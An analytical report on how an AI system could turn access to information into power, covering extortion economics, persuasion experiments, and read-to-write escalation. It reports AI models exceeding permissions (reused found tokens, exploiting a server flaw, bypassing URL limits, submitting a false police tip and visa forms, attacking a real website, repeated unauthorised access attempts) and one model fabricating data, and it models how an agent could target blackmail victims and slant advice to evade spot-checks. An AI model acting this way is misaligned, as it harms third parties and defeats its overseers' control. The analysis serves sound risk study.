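Criminals already use AI to find secrets and decide how much to charge for keeping them. Anthropic (2025) describes a hacker who used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The hacker threatened to publish stolen data rather than locking victims out of their systems. Claude helped choose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Claude did much of the work of turning the stolen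 files into leverage, but the hacker held the power over the victims.

Extortion statistics allow a rough comparison of the leverage attackers gain from read access and from write access. Attackers can steal files by reading them and sending out copies, but they need write access to lock a victim's systems. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, victims paid in 19% of all cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion. They paid in only 15% of the cases where attackers stole data without doing anything else. Since the 19% includes these cases, the rate for the others must have been higher than 19%. In the third quarter of 2025, the corresponding rates were 23% and 19%, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

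Other companies count differently and get higher figures. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis that 28% of all victims paid in 2025. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026) cites the response firm S-RM, which put the 2025 rate at 24%, up from 14% in 2024. Coveware's rates may be unusually low because they come from its own clients, who already have expert advice. Its comparison between theft and other attacks is more useful, because Coveware collected both numbers.

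The formula for the largest demand may explain the gap. A victim who pays to unlock their files can test the key immediately, but one who pays for deletion gets only a promise. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, advises boards to ask whether paying would change the chance, timing or severity of future harm. In the formula, that means asking how much the chance of exposure differs with and without payment.

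Paying a blackmailer often doesn't seem to keep the secret safe. When police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid another gang to delete its data, and that the gang then began extorting MIP's clients. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a Coveware specialist describes a victim who had paid eight times. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that a leak of the internal chats of a gang called Silent Ransom Group revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

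Stolen secrets still have some value to blackmailers. S-RM found that 30% of victims with fully working backups paid anyway, although some may have done so to recover faster. Refusing to pay can also lead to harm. When the state of Berlin turned down a demand for about $2.3 million, the attackers published more than five terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information, and much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the decision.

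### Many victims or well-chosen ones

Criminals can make up for a low success rate by threatening more people. The gang CL0P has repeatedly found a flaw in a widely used program, stolen data from as many of its users as possible and tried to extort each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many of the victims paid.

| Program attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
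|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases |

On these estimates, 50 to 75 organisations paid after the MOVEit attack. That is probably more than after the Accellion attack, even though the payment rate was a tenth as high, because MOVEit had so many more victims. After the Cleo attack, the number of victims didn't make up for how many refused to pay, as the stolen data was less sensitive and companies had learned how little they gained by paying. In 2025, CL0P stole much more sensitive data from users of Oracle's business software, but these victims were still among the least willing to negotiate or pay in any of its campaigns.

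Careful targeting has recently paid better. Silent Ransom Group went after prominent law firms, whose clients' secrets are among the most damaging a thief can find. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a few very large payments, many of them from this campaign, raised the average payment in its cases by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $1.9 million. The median payment fell by half, to $150,000, and the share of victims who paid reached a record low. An AI system that can read a whole company's email would be well placed to copy this approach, because it could look for the few people with the most to lose.

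### Coercion in espionage

Companies can hire lawyers and negotiators, but someone hiding an affair usually faces a blackmailer alone. Spy agencies have often targeted such people. In the 1950s, the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1962. The KGB also paid him, so fear may not have been his only motive. But every document he handed over was another crime to hide, so he had more to lose if he was exposed.

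Cases like Vassall's are well known but seem to be unusual. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people involved in espionage since 1947. Money, divided loyalties and resentment were all much more common motives than coercion. The study can't include spies who were never caught or people who refused to spy, so it doesn't show how often blackmail attempts succeed.

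In 1957, the KGB photographed the American columnist Joseph Alsop with a man in a Moscow hotel room and tried to blackmail him. Alsop refused and wrote a full account for the CIA. He kept his career, but the account reached J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, who spread the story among senior officials.

### Confessing, reporting and trying again

The option to confess limits what a blackmailer can demand. In the earlier example, the target loses 80 on average by refusing and 30 plus the demand by complying. If they could tell their family first and lose only 60, they would accept a demand of no more than 30. If they would lose less than 30 by confessing, they would accept no demand at all. US security clearance rules encourage disclosure by giving people credit for taking steps to reduce their vulnerability to pressure. Coveware similarly advises law firms to be open with their clients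 after a theft.

Reporting a threat does more damage to some blackmailers than to others. Suppose 15% of targets comply, 50% report the threat and the rest ignore it. A gang beyond the reach of the police could threaten a thousand people and expect 150 to comply. An AI agent inside a company might lose its access after the first report. If it threatened people one at a time, it could expect an average of only 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 people to comply before someone reported it. Threatening everyone at once would help only if those who complied could deliver what it wanted before the company shut it down.

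Better targeting would help such an agent more than a longer list of names. If 60% of its targets would comply and only 10% would report it, it could expect six to comply before the first report. It could also improve its chances by asking for small favours, which people may grant even if they half suspect a bluff. But to choose its targets well, it would have to predict how each person would react to a threat, and AI systems are still poor at predicting how one individual differs from others. For example, an executive's emails may reveal that he is having an affair, but not whether he would confess to it rather than comply.

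## Persuasion: changing what people decide by what they are told

Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what someone does: changing their incentives (as bribes and threats do), making an action easier for them, or giving them information. Persuasion is the third, and it changes only what the target believes, unlike blackmail, which changes what the target stands to lose. A system that reports to people needs no extra permission to try persuasion.

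### A prosecutor who controls only the evidence

Someone can sway a decision without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, and so convicts if the chance of guilt seems to be at least 50%. Both initially put that chance at 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report whatever the investigation finds.

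The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that each of these 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all. The conviction rate is therefore 60%, twice the share of defendants who are guilty.

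No investigation could get the judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. The judge starts out 30% sure of guilt, and the judge's belief, averaged over all possible results, must equal that 30%. If the judge convicts in a share c of cases and is at least 50% sure in each, those cases contribute at least 0.5c to the average. So 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, and c can't exceed 0.6.

The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants. With the investigation, the judge wrongly convicts 30, correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70 right verdicts.

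The result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't change the report after seeing it. If they could, they would always write "guilty" and the judge would ignore them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies sources that are credible only some of the time, which can be enough. Suppose the judge knows what share of reports are fakes that always say "guilty". If that share is no more than three in seven, the prosecutor can still win 60% of cases by making the genuine investigations stricter. Above that, the judge stops convicting anyone.

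The judge must also be rational, which here means understanding how the evidence was produced and drawing the correct conclusion from it. Real people are easier to persuade if they forget to ask why they are seeing this evidence and not some other, and harder to persuade if they refuse to change their minds.

In the original example, the prosecutor also knows what the judge believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption. Private records could help a persuader who lacks such knowledge. Suppose half of all judges are lenient and convict when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, while the other half are strict and require 75%. The highest possible conviction rate with a strict judge is 0.3 / 0.75, or 40%. A prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart does best with evidence strong enough for both kinds, and wins 40% of the time. One who has read each judge's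 past rulings can win 60% of cases before lenient judges and 40% before strict ones, for an average of 50%, a gain of ten percentage points.

### What a conversation does to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trial of AI persuasion. In it, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and people in Britain gave 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points more than in a control group, compared with 10.6 points for models told to offer facts and evidence. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

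Fact-checking found 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but the more persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

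Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a study in *Nature* that tested chatbots on voters before three elections. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

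News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month. About one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, said they had changed how they intended to vote. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not involved in the research, told Science News that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the other side's candidate but not their view of their own (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. This may be because fewer people had firm loyalties on that question.

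*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants argued by text about British policy without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
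|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

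### What private data adds

An AI system without private records could have produced nearly all of these effects. Researchers have to compare tailored and generic messages within the same experiment to find out what the records add.

The *Science* trial tested personalisation on the largest scale. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of a typical effect in the trial. No method added more than one point.

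*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that private data matters. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing the participant closer to its side. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance. The facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about half, but they did not help human opponents. Each condition had only 150 debates, however. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at a time, which left little room to present evidence, so personal details may have mattered more than they would in a longer chat.

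Other results are mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a system that attached records to the wrong person could be less persuasive than one with no records.

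Personalisation can also put people off. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people with an ordinary one, though the gap later narrowed. One of the two personalised chatbots had no information about its users on the first day, so the instruction to be personal, rather than the data, may have caused the reaction.

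Most of these trials gave the model only a few survey answers about each person, and none gave it anything like an inbox, where years of messages might show whom a person trusts and what worries them. Still, language models given long interviews with people are poor at predicting how one person differs from others, which a model must do to tailor a message.

Private records can also persuade by giving a system news that its listener doesn't have, which these trials didn't test. A system that has read a supplier's unpaid bills can tell a manager that the supplier is about to fail, and the manager may cancel the contract however the system words the news. Since most of the persuasion in the trials came from facts, a system may gain more influence from facts nobody else has than from knowing its listener's personality.

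### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion brings a system little power unless the person then acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign petitions, using eight real petitions and 14,779 people in Britain. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

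Versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had opposed or doubted the cause, but mostly got signatures from people who already supported it. Records of who already agrees could therefore help a system choose whom to ask, even if they barely improve what it says.

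AI can also raise money. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

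An AI that people like and trust doesn't always change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But those who consulted an AI made similar donations to those who consulted a person or nobody. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust in it without consistently changing their donations. The most likely reason the Save the Children result differed is that the researchers had told the AI to raise money and given it a strategy that had worked before.

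People gave up very little by taking these actions, since a signature is free and nobody could give away more than a small bonus. The trials did not measure whether anyone voted differently, paid a large sum or gave a stranger access to a computer, so they provide little evidence about requests that someone has good reason to refuse.

### Advisers whose advice people usually follow

People are less suspicious of a trusted adviser than of an opponent in a debate, who they know wants to win. If an AI's advice has usually been good, its client may stop checking it, and the AI can then steer a decision by choosing which options to mention and which to praise.

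In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 readers each choose an e-book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The table gives the share of readers who picked one and a detection score, which would be 100% if everyone noticed the promotion and named only sponsored books.

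| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The order of the books made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. But readers could still see the other books. An adviser that left out an option might have more influence, because clients can't choose an option they don't know about.

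Most of these readers cared little about the choice. Between 61% and 70% of them, depending on the group, took $1 instead of the book when the researchers offered it. People held to their own views more firmly in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which 400 people chose how to invest a pension. Those who started further from the AI's recommendation also ended further from it, and about 93% of the initial difference between people remained.

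How often people overrule an AI adviser varies. In the book experiment, 39% of the readers the chatbot openly steered chose something else. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their own first judgment, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. Adding an explanation can make people rely more on an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice with a poor justification, which suggests people judge the reasons they are given. In Akbulut and colleagues' own trial, people became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice as the days passed, whether or not it was personalised.

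Occasional checks offer weak protection against an adviser that rarely misleads. Suppose a manager checks a random 5% of an AI system's recommendations, and a check always exposes a slanted one. If the system slants a single recommendation, the manager has a 5% chance of catching it. If it slants ten, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 40%. Getting caught would reduce the system's influence, because people listen less to an adviser they suspect of bias (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). A system that wanted to keep its influence would therefore do best to slant only its recommendations on the few decisions that mattered most.

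Read access makes this kind of steering harder to catch. A manager can judge advice about a colleague they know well, but to properly check a summary of ten thousand documents they have never opened, they would have to do the reading they gave to the system.

### Whether AI could persuade far beyond human skill

AI is already better than human experts at changing opinions in short text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated individual results for 275 people in their first two experiments, and none of them beat the AI's average. Some people expect AI to become able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, which would make any output channel that reaches a person nearly as good as write access.

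One argument for this is that developers have only begun to train models to persuade. In the *Science* trial, picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A system could also learn from millions of conversations, far more than any person has in a lifetime. And a few cult leaders have persuaded followers to give up their savings, their families and even their lives, so persuasion can have much stronger effects than a 13-point shift on a questionnaire.

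The main argument against it is that AI seems to win by producing more evidence, rather than by finding words that work on people in ways no human has discovered. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

More evidence also brings diminishing returns. Across the groups in the experiment, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation, which is too fast for most people to take in.

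Cult leaders are a poor guide to what words alone can do, because they usually had receptive followers, years of contact and a community that rewarded obedience. Most of their rivals with similar gifts failed. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a computer and used only text chat to persuade several volunteers to let him out. But he kept the conversations private, and the volunteers knew that no real AI would escape.

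The trials support a large lead for AI systems over human experts in a single conversation, though most of that lead fades within months. They don't rule out much stronger effects from an AI system that someone talks to every day for years. If each conversation left a lasting shift of two points and the shifts added up, ten conversations would move someone by 20 points, but nobody has tested whether the shifts add up.

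### Persuasion against a person's own interests

Sceptics also argue that people resist being talked into things that would harm them, however skilled the persuader. The prosecutor example gives this some support, because the rational judge reached the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the evidence. In general, a rational listener can't expect to do worse by listening, so a persuader has to deceive them or exploit a mistake in their reasoning to harm them. The petition experiments are further evidence, since the AI mostly won signatures from people who already supported the cause.

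People are bad at noticing when an AI deceives them. In conversations studied by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

False information can lead people to act against their own interests even when they are trying to serve them. In 2024, Americans told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they had lost about $6.6 billion to investment fraud. The victims were trying to get richer, and they paid because they believed a false account of where their money was going. Similarly, an employee who would never knowingly help an intruder might give a password to someone they took for the company's support desk.

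Fraudsters fail with most of the people they contact, so these losses don't show that a fraudster could persuade any particular person. How much that matters depends on whether an AI system needs to persuade one specific person or any one of many. If only one official can approve a request and has a 2% chance of being persuaded, the system will almost certainly fail. If any of 50 employees could approve it, each with the same 2% chance, the system has a 64% chance of persuading at least one, provided that nobody who refuses warns the others.

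## When read access turns into write access

An AI system that can read a document containing a password has the password without asking anyone, whereas an intruder who asks an employee for it needs the employee to make a mistake.

Forecasts, secrets and arguments work by influencing people, who can disbelieve them or refuse to act. Information such as a password needs no human intermediary, because a machine checks that the password is correct and then lets whoever entered it do anything the account allows.

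A password or access key is useless to an AI system that can't send it to the machine that accepts it. A chatbot that can message only its user, for example, could only tell the user any passwords it had read. But many systems that people describe as read-only can send data to other machines, even if only to request a web page.

A system that reads a password may gain write access by logging in with it. Someone can accept this and still think real control requires write access, but they can't then treat the system's official list of permissions as the limit of what it can do.

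### Credentials in readable data

Employees paste passwords into emails and shared documents, and programmers leave them in code. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a working password. Someone who reads 50 messages has about a 0.5% chance of seeing one, while a system that reads 20,000 has an 86% chance.

AI agents have already found and used credentials this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, including one involving public data that a local government provides only for a fee. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the government's online property map sends visitors' browsers a settings file, which contained working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 used them to query the map's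 server directly.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model looking for revenue data tried keys it found in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. One key worked, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, but it gave access only to descriptions of the data. The model then made up the figures and attributed them to the site.

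In both cases, the credentials only let the model read more. But a token carries whatever permissions its issuer gave it, and a system looking for a token to read a database may find one that also allows changes to the data.

Reading a program's code can reveal a flaw that serves the same purpose as a password. During another Anthropic test, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. Nobody had given Claude Mythos Preview a credential for the university's server, but the model found a script there that would send back any file, including the script's own code. In that code, it found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and it used the flaw to complete its calculations.

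### The inbox

Many websites email users a link to reset a forgotten password, and some also email a code to confirm each login. Both methods are secure only if no one else can read the inbox, and an AI agent with read access can see these links and codes as they arrive. Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* quotes Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, who compares giving an agent your email to handing it "the keys to your digital life". His company sells protection against such risks, but he is right about how resets work.

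Permission to read email and permission to use a browser may together amount to write access to a shop or bank account, though neither looks like it alone. A system with both might take over the account by requesting a password reset, reading the reset email, and entering a new password on the website, unless the shop or bank also checks something that doesn't pass through the inbox. A system that could only read email couldn't request the reset or enter the new password.

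An inbox also gives outsiders a way to reach the system that reads it. Bhargava warns that an email may contain an instruction, such as to forward every message to a certain address, and that an agent can't always tell this apart from its user's instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, lets a stranger with no access of their own use whatever permissions the agent has.

### Grants wider than their labels

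In early 2025, the US Treasury gave a small team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the new administration's cost-cutting project, access to systems that pay out more than $5 trillion a year. Deccan Herald reports that the Treasury and the White House repeatedly described this access as "read-only". New York and other states sued.

*Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025) is a sworn account by a senior official at the bureau that runs the payment systems. The bureau planned to give direct access to just one person, Marko Elez. He had to use a laptop that recorded his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. He could edit copies of the systems' source code, but only in a separate environment where he couldn't change the live versions.

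On 5 February, Elez connected to the database of the Secure Payment System, through which government agencies create and certify payments, including large one-off sums. The next morning, staff discovered that they had mistakenly given him permission to write as well as read. They corrected the setting and began a forensic review. Elez had logged in only once, while database administrators supervised, and Gioeli believed Elez never knew he had write permission.

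Gioeli worked for the department that the states were suing, and staff were still reviewing the logs when the court received the affidavit on 11 February. Press reports had described wider access. According to Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity*, Wired reported on 4 February that Elez could write to two of the Treasury's most sensitive systems, and Talking Points Memo reported that he had changed source code. The mistake of 5 February can't explain reports from the day before, but they might stem from the copied code, which Elez was free to edit.

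Even on Gioeli's account, officials who had assessed the risks and were watching closely granted write access by accident. Elez apparently had no reason to test his permissions. An AI agent that tries one method after another until something works could find such a mistake without looking for it.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with more serious results. It had told Claude models taking a hacking test that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had reason to think their targets weren't real. But a faulty configuration connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code.

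A system can also read more than its label suggests. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not knowingly given the agent access to Signal. Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group.

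On an Android phone, Meta's Muse AI read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities operate their computers. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse read the messages where the device already displayed them, without breaking Signal's encryption, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. Meta called the incidents isolated and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

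Both the employee and Meta may be right. She had not connected Signal, but permission to read notifications covers every app that sends them. The Mac permission allowed more, since tools for operating a computer can press buttons as well as read the screen.

Apple has since separated accessibility access from broader control of the device, though permissions users had already granted remain in effect. Signal now blocks screenshots. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calling this remedy "incomplete" because an agent might still find message data in the device's files.

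### Browsers that submit forms

A browser has to send a request to a website's server to open a page, and the address in that request can carry information, such as the words of a search. When someone fills in a form, the browser sends the answers in much the same way. A tool that can only fetch pages therefore still has a limited way to send information out.

Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its fetching tools accept, partly to block attacks that hide commands in a request. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, got around the limit by using free URL shorteners.

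In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including an appeal for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe any suspect. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

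Claude agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. In other tests, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before the final step, but it submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

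These submissions had little effect. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. A State Department spokesman said all the visa applications were incomplete, so none were processed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Somebody would normally review both kinds of request, so these forms are closer to an output channel than to write access. But a browser can also submit forms that place an order or change an account's settings, and those may take effect without any review.

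Anthropic didn't discover the police tip until 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. The company has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### Keys in sensor data

Cameras and other sensors can also expose credentials. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) explains that a working device gives off sound, heat, light or radio waves, which often vary with what it is calculating. Such an unintended leak is called a side channel.

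In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (2023), Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered a smart card's secret key from video of the power light on the card's reader. Different steps of a calculation draw slightly different amounts of power, which made the light flicker too faintly and quickly for a person to notice. Many cameras record each frame row by row, so when the light fills the picture, every row gives a separate measurement of its brightness. On a recent phone, this raised the rate from 60 measurements a second, which would be too slow to capture the flicker, to about 60,000.

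The attack needed several conditions:

- The light's brightness had to vary with the device's power use.
- The card's software had to have a known flaw that linked its power use or timing to the secret key.
- The camera needed a clear, zoomed-in view of the light, in this case from 16 metres away.
- The reader had to keep using the key for about an hour while the camera recorded.

Few camera feeds would meet all of these conditions, and opaque tape over the light would have stopped the attack. In a second demonstration, the researchers recovered a key from a phone by filming the light on speakers connected to the same USB hub. The key was for an encryption scheme that mathematicians had already broken in 2022.

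An AI system with access to ordinary security cameras might learn some credentials even if nobody has written them down. *Watch and Crack* (2026), a paper on working out passwords from smart-glasses video, cites earlier work that inferred PINs from the movement of a person's arm. That system found the right PIN within three attempts 83.1% of the time, using video filmed from behind with no view of the hand or screen.

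### Mathematics that could expose a key

In all these cases, someone or something exposed a credential, a flaw or an excessive permission. A mathematical discovery could make it possible to calculate a secret key from information meant to be public.

In many secure systems, the owner signs commands with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. In principle, someone could calculate the secret key from the public one, but if the mathematics is sound, this would take far too long to be practical. A fast enough shortcut would let a person or an AI system sign commands as the owner after reading only public information, so restricting access to private records wouldn't prevent it.

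On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies judge that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

Three US agencies had reached a similar judgement on 2 December, saying that the discoveries affected some systems in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). One of the three, the National Security Agency, used stronger language in a separate notice that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models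 Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements are compatible if an attack is not yet practical but could become so, though neither the agencies nor the companies have explained the difference.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures, which prevent unauthorised changes, or only the encryption that keeps messages private. The difference matters for a system like Bitcoin, where a valid signature is enough to spend someone's money.

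Replacing the vulnerable mathematics would restore the boundary between read and write access. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists attacks by quantum computers, rest on different principles that don't share those weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

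### Keeping reading and writing apart

Good engineering can prevent most of these failures. Operators can start by giving a system its own read-only account and keeping other accounts' credentials out of the data it reads. Bhargava recommends that agents have their own identities and only the permissions a task requires.

Access permissions can stop an AI agent even when it ignores instructions. In the autumn of 2026, the security company NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts, including email and calendars. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that none of the attempts reached any employee data.

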